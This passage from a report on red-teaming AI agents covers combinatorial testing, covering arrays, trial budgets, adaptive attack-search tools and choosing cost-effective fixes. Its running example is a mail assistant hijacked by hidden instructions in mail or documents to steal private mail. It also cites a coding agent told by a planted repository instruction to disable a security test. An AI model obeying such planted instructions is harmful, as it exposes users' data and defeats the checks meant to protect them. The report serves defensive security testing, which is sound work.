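| Up to 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| Up to 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
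| Up to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software; the other failures arose naturally. No failure involved more than six factors, and in every column at least half involved one or two. Testing only pairs would have missed 3% of the failures in the medical devices but 38% of those in the network security software, which is probably the closest of the six categories to a red team's work.

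NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but only within reason. The table includes only failures that somebody found, and failures that need many factors are harder to find. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff's *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* links hard-to-reproduce bugs to a larger number of interacting factors.

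### Covering arrays

If each failure depends on only a few factors, one test can check many combinations at once. A covering array is a table with one row per test and one column per factor, arranged so that every combination of values for any two factors (or any three, and so on) appears in at least one row. In NIST's example with ten on/off settings, testing every configuration would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests, but 13 tests cover every three-way combination.

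NIST's array can cover every three-way combination of ten on/off settings in 13 tests because each test covers many combinations at once. There are 120 ways to choose three settings out of ten, and each choice has eight on/off patterns, which makes 960 combinations. Each test contains 120 of them, so eight tests would be enough if no combination were repeated. For $n$ settings with $v$ values each, the number of tests needed to cover all $t$-way combinations grows in proportion to $v^t \log n$. Adding settings therefore requires few extra tests, while going from pairs to triples multiplies the number of tests by roughly $v$.

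A small pairwise array is easy to build by hand. Suppose the mail assistant has three capabilities that can each be turned on or off: reading content from strangers (A), accessing the mailbox (B), and sending data outside (C).

1. Write down the four on/off patterns for A and B.
2. Fill in C so that it takes both values in the two tests with A off, and again in the two with A on. The same must be true for B.
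3. If C is off in the first test, these conditions force the rest of the column.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

These four tests contain all 12 pairwise combinations, whereas testing every combination of the three switches would take eight tests. But the theft of mail needs all three switches on, and none of the four tests has that, so a team that ran this array would see no theft and might declare the assistant safe. Tests 2 to 4 are the pairs of properties that Meta's Rule of Two permits. If the team had started the C column with "on", the fourth test would have had all three switches on and the theft could have occurred. A pairwise array can catch a three-way failure only by luck, so it is safer to enter any combination that already worries the team as the first row and build the rest of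 the table around it.

Adding a fourth switch, D, for whether the assistant keeps notes between sessions, takes only one more test. If D is off in test 1 and on in tests 2 to 4, the only combinations still missing are D off with A on, D off with B on, and D off with C on. A fifth test with D off and A, B and C on covers all three.

A failed test in a larger array doesn't show which combination caused the failure. A test with ten settings contains 120 three-way combinations, and any of them could be the cause. In ordinary software, a tester can rule out any combination that also appears in a passing test. A language model may pass by chance, so the team has to apply the removal test to the most likely candidates.

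### Where AI systems fit the method badly

Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI. NIST (2024) runs a project on combinatorial testing of AI-enabled systems, and *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues) applies the method to language models. But one reason NIST gives for the small number of factors doesn't apply to these models. In ordinary programs, most branching statements, which determine what the program does next, depend on few variables. Among 7,685 such statements in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 98% on at most three. A language model's reply can depend on every word of the prompt. The method is better justified for the ordinary software around the model, such as its permissions, tools and filters.

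An ordinary covering array also doesn't account for order. For events an agent handles, such as reading an email, opening a document and saving a note, running all the events in one sequence and then in reverse in a second test covers every pair in both orders. This wouldn't work for 12 ways of rewriting a prompt, because hardly any prompt would still be usable after all 12 rewrites.

Covering arrays reduce the number of tests by including many techniques in each one, but techniques can block one another. If one technique makes every attack fail, the other combinations in that test go untested, although the array counts them as covered. One remedy is to limit how many techniques each test contains. *TCARD* (2026) did this with 15 components of ordinary, harmless prompts, using exactly three per prompt in a fixed order. It tried 21 of the 455 possible sets of three. Each prompt includes three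 pairs, so 21 prompts can include at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, whereas 35 well-chosen prompts could include every pair exactly once.

Failures may also depend on wording that no factor captures. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using accidental damage rather than attacks. It combined five kinds of image degradation with five kinds of typing error, each at four strengths, for a total of 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. It then counted only questions that a model still answered correctly after each of the 40 changes on its own. For Qwen2.5-VL, 28.7% of those questions failed under at least one combination, although only 0.5% of the combined tests failed.

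The failures were concentrated on certain questions. About a fifth of the questions failed under two or more combinations, nearly five times as many as one would expect if all questions were equally fragile. Testing only at full strength would miss some failures, since 14% of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at full strength failed at some other setting. One reason is that Wan and Wang generated new typing errors at each strength, so a weaker version could misspell different words. An array that lists "typing errors, strength 4" as one value doesn't record which words were misspelled, even if that affects the model's answer.

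### How often to run each test

Results also vary from run to run. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* assumes that a test either passes or fails. But *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which studied 400 automated attacks on one target, found that one model took 98 different paths in 100 runs and fully succeeded in 56% of those runs. The study recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of model and target.

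If trials are independent, the formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^n$, also gives the number of trials $n$ needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure with probability $p$ at least once:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a failure that occurs 5% of the time, this gives 58.4, so the team needs 59 trials. A 20% failure takes 14 trials and a 1% failure takes 299. Thirty trials would reveal a 5% failure only about 79% of the time. At 59 trials each, the 132 pairs take 7,788 trials for a single prompt on a single model, while NIST's array of 13 tests takes 767.

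When a model's responses have little randomness, the team will learn more from testing 59 different wordings than from running exactly the same test 59 times. Wan and Wang set their two Qwen models to choose the most likely next word each time, which removes most of the randomness. When they reran the failures, about 90% failed again, and fewer than 1% of a matched set of passes turned into failures. Testing different wordings gives an estimate of the average across wordings, but a single wording may be much more dangerous than that average.

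### What existing tests already cover

Before writing new tests, a team can check which combinations its existing tests include, as NIST suggests. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Devil is in the Context* for nine public collections of prompt injection tests. They classified each attack on nine dimensions with two possible values each, such as whether the user can see the hidden instruction and whether it changes the agent's memory. Nine dimensions give 512 complete configurations, too many to cover, so they counted pairs. The 36 pairs of dimensions have four combinations each, or 144 in total, and 19 of these (13.2%) occurred in none of the collections. Of the 36 combinations with the less common value on both dimensions, 15 were missing.

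One of the collections contains 208,095 attacks, so the gaps don't come from a lack of tests. In principle, a pairwise array needs only six tests to cover every pair of values for nine factors with two values each. Six tests would be weak evidence about a defence, and some of the full configurations may be impossible to build, but the comparison shows that a collection's size is a poor guide to its coverage. The researchers also rewrote 40 existing test cases so that each had three chosen properties at once. The new versions revealed successful attacks that the original 40 had missed.

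*AutoPI* (2026) recommends reporting coverage alongside the attack success rate. It notes that Google DeepMind rewards its automated red teamer for finding different techniques, but not for rewording old ones. *SoK* (2026) sorts prompt injections into six classes of construction. It suggests measuring coverage by the number of classes tried instead of the number of prompts sent, but hasn't shown that this saves time.

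Coverage figures depend on which dimensions a team crosses. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated tester for agents like OpenClaw, crossed 9 risk categories with 12 attack strategies, for 108 combinations. Its first 500 successful attacks covered more than 95 of these combinations for one type of test and more than 65 for another. As with the tests Cisco recommends, these figures don't show which strategies the tool tried together.

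### Letting results guide the next test

A covering array is fixed before testing starts, whereas adaptive methods use the results so far to choose what to try next. An early example is *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which arranges attacks in a grid, with categories of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other. As the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it, the program picks a stored prompt and a target cell, rewrites the prompt to suit that cell, and tries it on the model. It then keeps the better of the new prompt and the cell's current one. Because each prompt is compared only with others for the same cell, one very effective style can't displace the rest.

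The method's developers acknowledge that someone has to choose the categories beforehand and that the size of the grid limits how many prompts it can hold. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps all the prompts in each cell that score above a threshold. This preserves different failures that share a cell but brings back the problem of duplicates. To search for joint vulnerabilities, a team could put the first technique on one axis of the grid and the second on the other, so 12 techniques would give 132 cells plus an empty diagonal.

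Li, Li and Shao (2026), in *TreeTeaming*, don't fix the categories. Their system tests models that accept both images and text, and it grows a tree with broad ideas as branches and specific strategies as leaves. In each round it either refines an existing strategy or invents a new one. It refines the strategy with the highest success rate, provided that the rate exceeds a threshold and the system has refined that strategy fewer than twice. If no strategy qualifies, it invents a new one. After $N$ strategies, out of a maximum of 15, the threshold is

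$$\max\{\,0.4 \times (1 - N/15),\; 0.1\,\}.$$

With three strategies in the tree, a strategy's success rate has to exceed 32% for the system to refine it further, and with six it has to exceed 24%. The system therefore becomes more likely to refine existing strategies as the tree grows. But it measures each strategy on only 50 requests, so a strategy whose true rate is 30% would miss the 24% threshold about one time in five, and the system would pass over it for that round.

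Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 89.5% across 12 models, with up to five refinements of each test. It makes sense for an attacker to concentrate on what works best, but a red team may have less reason to, because the developer learns little new when the team improves a strategy that already works 80% of the time.

### Even coverage or known weak areas

Wan and Wang's data allow a direct comparison, because they ran all 400 combinations and could then calculate what a smaller budget would have found. With 25 combined tests per question, each order of testing found this share of the vulnerable questions:

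| Order of testing | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke three other models first | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than chance, but even the best of the 64 found fewer vulnerable questions than starting with the strongest damage. Choosing tests by other models' past failures worked better still, especially when few tests were run. With ten tests, this method found about 70% of the vulnerable questions, compared with about 30% for strongest-first. By 200 tests, the difference had nearly disappeared. Building a record of past failures from nothing would take more than 300,000 calls to other models, so the method makes sense mainly for a team that already has one.

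*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) found a drawback to concentrating tests on the most successful combinations. It describes each test prompt by features such as topic, politeness and spelling mistakes. Eight features with five values each make 390,625 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each. Its program starts with random combinations, mixes the features of the most successful ones, changes a few features at random and repeats. Across six language models, its tests caused failures at an average of 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative. Two of the alternatives, random testing and a method based on four-way combinations, did about equally well.

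The researchers then grouped all the failures by similarity and checked how many groups each method had reached. On four of the six models, the guided search found more failures than random testing but reached fewer groups. On DeepSeek-V3, it reached 79% of the groups, compared with 89% for random testing. Sorokin and colleagues say this happens mainly on weaker models, where failures are easy to trigger. Their search did reach slightly more groups on GPT-5-chat (98% against 96%), but DeepSeek-V3, where it reached fewer, is a large cloud model. The same automated judge guided the search and scored the final results, so some of the extra failures may be judging mistakes that the search learned to trigger.

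Concentrating on known weak areas finds more failures per test, but the failures may be less varied. The gain in failures per test is probably smaller against human attackers than in Wan and Wang's experiment, because an attacker who finds the usual combinations blocked will try others, while typing errors don't change in response to testing.

### When a test is worth running

A test is worth its cost if the result could change what the company does. Suppose a combination would cost the company $L$ if it works and nobody fixes it, a fix costs $K$ (less than $L$), and the team believes with probability $q$ that it works. Without a test, the company takes the cheaper of fixing at once, at cost $K$, and accepting an expected loss of $qL$. A perfectly reliable test would let it pay for the fix only when the combination works, at an expected cost of $qK$. The test therefore saves

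$$\min(K,\,qL) - qK.$$

With $L$ = $100,000 and $K$ = $20,000, the test is worth $800 if $q$ is 1%, $16,000 if $q$ is 20% and $4,000 if $q$ is 80%. When a serious combination very probably works, the company should fix it and test other combinations instead.

In information theory, a yes-or-no result is most informative when both answers are equally likely. When harm is taken into account, the best value of $q$ moves from 50% to $K/L$, which is 20% here. If the loss were $1 million, the best value would fall to 2%. So a team should test some unlikely combinations if the harm would be very large. If the fix costs more than the loss, no result would justify the fix, so the test is worth nothing.

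No real test is perfectly reliable. For example, 59 trials without a failure only make a failure rate above 5% unlikely. The probabilities are also guesses, and least trustworthy for combinations nobody has thought about. A team that spent its whole budget according to this formula would never test those combinations.

### Dividing the budget

A workable rule is to spend about 60% of the runs on combinations that rank high or resemble past failures, 20% on even coverage and 20% on combinations nobody expects to work. No experiment has established these shares. The advantage of past failures in Wan and Wang's comparison is a reason to make the first share the largest, and the narrower spread in *STELLAR* is a reason not to give it everything. With 1,000 runs, a team could use them like this:

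| Purpose | Runs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Known weak areas | 590 | Ten combinations, 59 trials each |
| Even coverage | 195 | An array of 13 configurations, each with 15 wordings |
| Unexpected combinations | 215 | 180 combinations drawn at random from the untested ones, one run each, and 35 runs to repeat any successes |

The array would include every three-way combination of ten settings at least 15 times. If a combination causes failures 20% of the time, 15 tests would have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one.

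The last row uses single runs because searching for a failure is different from showing that there is none. Suppose 2% of the untested combinations are dangerous and each of those works half the time. Testing 180 combinations once each gives an 84% chance of at least one success. Testing three combinations 59 times each takes nearly the same number of runs but gives only about a 6% chance, because all three are probably harmless. Successes from single runs need repeating, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies would produce about two false alarms in 180 runs.

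Random draws can only combine factors that somebody has listed. An array built only from the settings of Cline's sorting agent would have missed the shared cache, as an attack tree would have. Part of the reserve should therefore go to having someone outside the team look for missing factors, such as shared storage, inherited credentials or a tool that another department has just added.

The team can revise the shares after each round. The reserve should grow if it reveals serious failures that were ranked low or left out of the ranking. A round in which the reserve reveals no failures is weaker evidence for shrinking it, because in the example above, 180 single runs would find nothing 16% of the time even though one untested combination in fifty is dangerous.

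## Choosing fixes that break the most important combinations

A company that scores its findings one at a time will probably start with prompt injection (F1). In the earlier example, F1, which lets instructions hidden in mail control the assistant, scored 7.2 on OWASP's scale for agents, compared with 5.5 for rudeness. But even if the company fixed F1 completely, an outsider who can also edit a shared document would still have a 5% chance of stealing private mail. Fixing F4, the missing confirmation step, would stop the theft altogether.

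| Condition removed | Calculation | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) × 0.5 | 14% |
| F1: obeys hidden instructions in mail | 0.1 × 0.5 | 5% |
| F2: obeys hidden instructions in documents | 0.2 × 0.5 | 10% |
| F3: can read the whole mailbox | No mail to steal | 0% |
| F4: sends data out without confirmation | No way to send it | 0% |

F3 and F4 are choke points for the theft, because both minimal combinations contain them. Only F4 is a choke point for the fraudulent messages in the employee's name, since that attack doesn't need F3. Choke points also depend on the attacker. An outsider who can send mail but can't edit documents can get in only through F1, so F1 is a choke point against that attacker too.

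### The cheapest set of fixes

Let $M_1, \dots, M_k$ be the minimal combinations that the company has decided to break. Each available fix $j$ costs $c_j$ and removes a set of conditions $R_j$. Let $x_j = 1$ if the company adopts fix $j$ and $x_j = 0$ if it doesn't. The problem is then

$$\min \sum_j c_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j:\, R_j \cap M_i \neq \emptyset} x_j \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

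To satisfy the constraint, the fixes must remove at least one condition from every combination. If each fix removes a single condition and all fixes take the same effort, choosing them is the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest set that shares at least one member with each of several given sets.

For the mail assistant, the company wants to break {F1, F3, F4} and {F2, F3, F4} to prevent the theft, and {F1, F4} and {F2, F4} to prevent the fraud. It can ignore the two theft combinations, because any set of fixes that breaks {F1, F4} also breaks {F1, F3, F4}, and any set that breaks {F2, F4} also breaks {F2, F3, F4}. The company can then either remove F4 or remove both F1 and F2. If every fix costs the same, removing F4 is the better choice. But if one round of retraining could remove both F1 and F2, that would also count as a single fix, and the company would have to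 compare its cost with the cost of removing F4.

Someone also has to decide which combinations are important enough to include. A company could take every high-impact entry from its ranked lists, including the hypothetical ones. If it can't afford to break them all, it can choose the fixes that reduce risk the most within a fixed budget. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes this budgeted version of the problem as common in research on attack graphs.

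### The greedy method and its limits

In the early 2000s, network security researchers Jha, Sheyner and Wing showed in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that it is easy to check whether a given set of measures is enough to stop an intruder. An analyst deletes every attack step that the measures prevent and sees whether the intruder can still reach the goal. But finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case.

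Jha and colleagues used the example of a network with two computers behind a firewall and four kinds of attack step. Three of the four were each necessary for the intruder to succeed, so preventing any one of them would have stopped the attack. Without the fourth, the intruder could still succeed but would set off an alarm. When the researchers added two computers, four more kinds of step, and more vulnerabilities and firewall settings, the attack graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links.

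For larger problems, they proposed a greedy method: choose the condition that occurs in the most unbroken combinations, cross those combinations off, and repeat until none are left. When fixes differ in cost, a team can divide the number of combinations each fix would break by its cost. In the version without costs, the method never needs more than $H_d$ times the smallest possible number of removals, where

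$$H_d = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d}$$

and $d$ is the largest number of combinations that any one condition belongs to. For $d = 10$ this factor is about 2.9, and for $d = 100$ it is about 5.2.

The greedy method can choose more fixes than necessary, even on a short list. Suppose that, of six combinations, condition A occurs in combinations 1 to 4, B in 1, 2 and 5, and C in 3, 4 and 6. The method removes A first because that breaks four combinations, then has to remove both B and C to break the last two. Removing only B and C would have broken all six. A team can catch this particular mistake by checking at the end whether it can drop any chosen fix.

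Sometimes the method does much better than its guarantee. In the earlier example of a harm with three stages and ten alternatives at each, every condition occurs in 100 of the 1,000 minimal combinations. The guarantee is useless here because it allows about 51 removals and there are only 30 conditions. But after the method removes one alternative, the others at the same stage still occur in 100 unbroken combinations each, while those at the other stages occur in only 90. It therefore removes all ten alternatives at one stage, and ten removals is the fewest that can break every combination.

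Most red teams won't need the greedy method. Twenty candidate fixes form about a million possible sets, and a computer can check them all. At that size, finding the combinations of vulnerabilities and estimating the cost of each fix is harder than choosing the best set.

Jha and colleagues also split the choice into two stages. They first look for a small set of attack steps to prevent, then for a small set of measures that prevents them. This can overlook a better fix that removes several conditions at once. For the mail assistant, the company would choose F4 in the first stage, because one condition is fewer than two, and would never consider retraining as a way to remove both F1 and F2. Choosing among the actual fixes from the start is safer.

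In *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, Noel, Jajodia and colleagues looked for changes to a network's initial conditions that would guarantee the safety of particular resources. This is practical because administrators can change settings directly, whereas attack steps only result from those settings. In *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs*, Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2012) objected that earlier methods sought exact solutions, which don't scale, and treated fixes as independent. Patching many machines may cost little more than patching one. Likewise, a filter for hidden instructions might cost the company about the same for mail and documents as for mail alone.

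### Two measures of importance

Reliability engineers have a longer tradition of asking which part of a system matters most. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, presents several measures, and two of them are especially useful here. Birnbaum importance, which dates from 1969, is the harm's probability when a condition certainly holds minus its probability when the condition is absent:

$$I_B(i) = P(\text{harm} \mid i \text{ holds}) - P(\text{harm} \mid i \text{ absent}).$$

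The improvement potential is the harm's current probability minus its probability when the condition is absent. It equals the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the condition's own probability. For the theft of mail, the figures are:

| Condition | Its own probability | Theft if it certainly holds | Theft if absent | Birnbaum importance | Improvement potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
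| F2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| F4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| F3 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

F1 ranks first by Birnbaum importance and F3 ranks last, but F3 and F4 tie for first by improvement potential, with F1 third. The rankings differ because Birnbaum importance ignores how likely the condition is now. F3 already holds all the time, so it can't get worse. F1 works only 20% of the time, and if a model update made the assistant obey every hidden instruction in mail, the chance of theft would rise from 14% to 50%.

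To find out how much a complete fix would achieve, a company should therefore use the improvement potential. Birnbaum importance is better for deciding which rates to watch after an update, because it measures how much the chance of theft changes when each rate changes.

The right measure for partial fixes depends on whether the fixes cut each finding's rate by the same number of percentage points or by the same proportion. Taking ten percentage points off F1's rate lowers the chance of theft by 4.5 points, while the same cut to F4's rate lowers it by only 2.8. But halving F1's rate lowers the chance of theft by 4.5 points, and halving F4's lowers it by 7. PTC's *Birnbaum Importance Measure*, a software manual, recommends the Birnbaum ranking when every event takes the same effort to improve, which for these findings would have to mean the same effort per percentage point.

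Rausand also suggests using Birnbaum importance to decide which estimates need better data. The team should also consider how uncertain each rate is. The standard error is about 2.8 points for F1's rate, 4.2 for F2's and 11 for F4's. Multiplying each error by the finding's Birnbaum importance gives roughly 1.3, 1.7 and 3.1 points of uncertainty in the chance of theft. So the company should run its next trials on F4, even though F1 and F2 have higher Birnbaum importance.

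Rausand warns that Birnbaum's definition assumes independent components. If F1 and F2 share a cause, fixing it would remove both and reduce the theft to zero, but neither row of the table shows this. The company also can't add up the last column, because fixing either F3 or F4 is worth 14 points and fixing both is still worth only 14. Similarly, human approval lowered no scores in the healthcare study once developers had hardened everything else. After choosing one fix, a team needs to recalculate the value of the others.

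### Costs, partial fixes and lost usefulness

A complete fix is often unavailable or too disruptive. Rausand's "credible improvement potential" allows for this by using the rate that a realistic improvement would leave, instead of zero. Suppose, as before, that outsiders attempt ten thefts a year and each success costs the company $100,000. With invented costs and effects, the yearly figures for five possible fixes might be:

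| Fix | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Cost of fix | Lost usefulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | $140,000 | $0 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Filter mail (F1 falls to 4%) | 6.8% | $68,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $83,000 |
| Retrain the model (F1 falls to 5%, F2 to 2.5%) | 3.7% | $37,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $97,000 |
| Ask before sending data out (F4 falls to 5%) | 1.4% | $14,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $49,000 |
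| Limit access to the current email thread (a theft costs $5,000) | 14% | $7,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $67,000 |
| Remove the sending tool | 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $150,000 | $151,000 |

Removing the sending tool is the only fix that makes the theft impossible, but it costs more than doing nothing because staff lose a tool they use every day. Limiting access to the current thread leaves the chance of theft unchanged but greatly reduces what a thief can take. The confirmation step is cheapest overall, provided people read what they approve. The figures in the table are based on people approving one attempted theft in ten. If they approved half, the chance of theft would be 7% and the total cost would rise to $105,000, so limiting access would be the better choice.

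The value of the mail filter also depends on the other fixes. The filter costs $15,000 and saves $72,000 in expected losses on its own, but only another $7,200 if a working confirmation step is already in place.

*Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022) applied this kind of analysis to an industrial control system. Each control lowers the probability that an attacker can exploit a class of vulnerability, but it also costs money and causes inconvenience, such as downtime or a system that is harder to use. The result is a Pareto frontier, the sets of controls that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. This avoids putting a price on inconvenience, and that price is probably the least reliable column in the table above. If the company compared fixes only by expected losses and combined cost, it could rule out retraining, since the confirmation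 step costs less and prevents more theft. But retraining might also prevent harms that the table doesn't count.

Partial fixes are less effective against repeated attempts. Even with the confirmation step, an outsider who makes ten independent attempts on the same employee has about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once. With only the mail filter, the chance is about 51%.

### What the calculation can miss

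A hitting set is guaranteed to break only the combinations on the list. Suppose the assistant also obeys instructions in calendar invitations, which nobody has tested. Fixing F1 and F2 would leave that route open, but fixing F3 or F4 would still work. If the missing route is instead a way to send data out, such as a link in the assistant's reply, fixing F4 would fail but fixing F3 would not. The company therefore has good reason to limit both what the assistant can read and where it can send data, even though either limit would be enough on the current map. A team can add this to the formal problem by requiring the fixes to remove at least two conditions from each combination instead of one. Removing F3 and F4 would do this for the theft, while the fraud would require removing F1, F2 and F4.

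The calculation also assumes that a fix completely removes a condition. Alhajjar and colleagues at RAND judged that developers can only partly patch many AI vulnerabilities, and even training on mixtures of attack skills reduced harmful replies without eliminating them. A team that counted F1 as gone after such training would overestimate its protection. If the team counts only fixes that work regardless of what the model does, it has to rule out F1 and F2 and consider F3 and F4. Meta's Rule of Two follows similar logic.

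A fix can also open new paths, which a map drawn before the fix would not show. If the company adds a second model to check outgoing mail, that model reads text an attacker may have written, so it could also obey hidden instructions. If the confirmation step annoys people enough, they may paste their mail into a private chatbot that the company has never tested.

Attackers may also change routes. Suppose an outsider has time for only one route and picks mail, which succeeds 10% of the time. After the company fixes F1, the outsider switches to documents, the next best route, and succeeds 5% of the time. The fix has halved the risk, but anyone relying on a log of past attacks, all by mail, would conclude that it had eliminated the risk. Jha and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the intruder takes the most promising route wherever there is a choice. *Security Games on Series-Parallel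 Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) considers attackers who leave a route after a failure, try elsewhere and come back later. It proves that calculating the optimal outcome exactly is computationally hard in some networks, even when most of the barriers allow no more than two attempts each. A red team with a small map can let its testers choose their own route after each fix.

### Controls at a shared boundary

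OpenAI's August 2026 guide *Agent security in the enterprise* advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a payment system should enforce spending limits, and network controls should stop sensitive data from reaching unapproved destinations. In this report's terms, a control like this is a choke point. An attacker might manipulate the agent through mail, documents or an undiscovered route, but the data must still pass through the network controls to get out.

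The guide's main example is a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. A hidden instruction in the code repository tells the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The repository's rules block unsafe changes, and the agent can propose changes but not merge them. The instruction may still waste the agent's time, but it can't change the software the company runs.

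The mail assistant's confirmation step therefore shouldn't be a sentence in its standing instructions. An outsider who has taken control through F1 could probably get the assistant to ignore that sentence too, which would defeat the fix for F4. If the mail server instead refuses to send the assistant's messages to unapproved addresses, the outsider can't bypass the check by manipulating the assistant. This check wouldn't stop a fraudulent message to a colleague whose address is already approved, so the company would need to decide whether internal messages require approval too.

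OpenAI also warns that controlling what an agent sends isn't enough by itself. If an agent summarises customer records and drafts replies, having a human approve each message doesn't remove the agent's access to the records or stop them from leaking by another permitted path. The guide recommends limiting both data access and outward effects, though it acknowledges that heavy controls can push people towards less governed tools. OpenAI sells agents and gives no test results for these controls, but its reasoning about boundaries is consistent with EchoLeak and the Cline compromise, where several steps depended on a shared resource or a way out.

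### Retesting the whole combination

After a fix, repeating the original attack is necessary but not sufficient, because the fix may have stopped only one wording or one route. A fuller retest would include these steps:

1. Run the original attack from beginning to end, then repeat it with new wordings written by someone who knows how the fix works.
2. Try every other combination that leads to the same harm, including those that ranked low because an easier one existed.
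3. Start from the middle, as if the attacker had already completed the early steps or kept something from before the fix.
4. Check that the assistant can still do its job. If it can no longer read any mail, the theft will fail for the wrong reason.

Starting tests partway through the attack also saves trials. In the invented example, the chance of theft with the confirmation step in place is 1.4%, so the team needs 213 complete attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one theft. If testers start with an assistant that has already accepted the hostile instruction, the failure rate is 5%, and 59 trials give the same 95% chance of seeing a failure. With only 59 complete attempts, the team would have a 44% chance of seeing no theft. Complete attempts are still worth running because they are the only check on how the steps work together.

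OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination as a standard part of security testing. It also recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a different environment. An update may let a read-only connector write data, so the company should block the new function until someone has reviewed it. The same update could restore a combination that the company broke months earlier, and the team will notice only if it has kept the old attack and reruns it.

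Retesting should also cover what an earlier attack left behind. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may not invalidate credentials it has already passed to another service. Cline had a similar problem with its npm credential.

### When the parts belong to different companies

The company may have bought its model from one supplier and the sending tool from another. Only the model's developer can retrain it to resist F1 and F2, but the company can limit access to the mailbox (F3), and either the company or the tool's supplier can add a confirmation step (F4). In OpenAI's account of shared responsibility, a provider that runs an agent platform secures the service, while the customer decides which data the agent may read and what authority it has. The customer can therefore often break the combination without waiting for the developer to improve the model.

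It should still tell the others, because their parts may be dangerous in other products. This can be difficult. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) classified the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 46, about 17%, explained how to report AI vulnerabilities. The most common approach was to leave existing policies unchanged.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Eight of the systems coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report, but the paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when their models might have the same flaw. Someone who discovered a flaw that affected several developers usually had to fill in several forms, each with between 7 and 53 fields.

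FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting form that accepts every kind of flaw, following a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others. It has six required fields, produces a report that software can read, and suggests recipients based on the system affected. The reporter chooses which developers, security agencies and databases receive the report, and the service doesn't store it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes a related system in which coordination centres tag reports and organisations subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model.

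These proposals are mainly for a flaw that several systems share, where each developer has the whole problem and has to fix its own product. In a combination, each company has only part of the problem and one fix can be enough, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The model's developer can blame the customer for giving the assistant too much access, and the tool's supplier can say that its tool sent the message it was told to send. Longpre and colleagues leave supply chain flaws, such as those that spread through dependencies on another company's model, to future work. They also haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to faster fixes.

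A report on a combination should list each condition, who controls it and which single changes would break the attack. It should also include evidence that the whole attack works, since a supplier that sees only its own part may reasonably close the report as intended behaviour. Sending the full chain to everyone makes it more likely to leak before anyone has fixed it. The reporter could send the full chain to one coordinator and give each supplier only what it needs to reproduce its part.

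The companies also need to agree on when to publish. If the tool's supplier fixes its part first and explains why, attackers may learn how to use the model's weakness with a different tool. Longpre and colleagues found that only two of the 12 systems, those run by Google and the coordination centre CERT, asked whether the reporter had made the flaw public or was about to.
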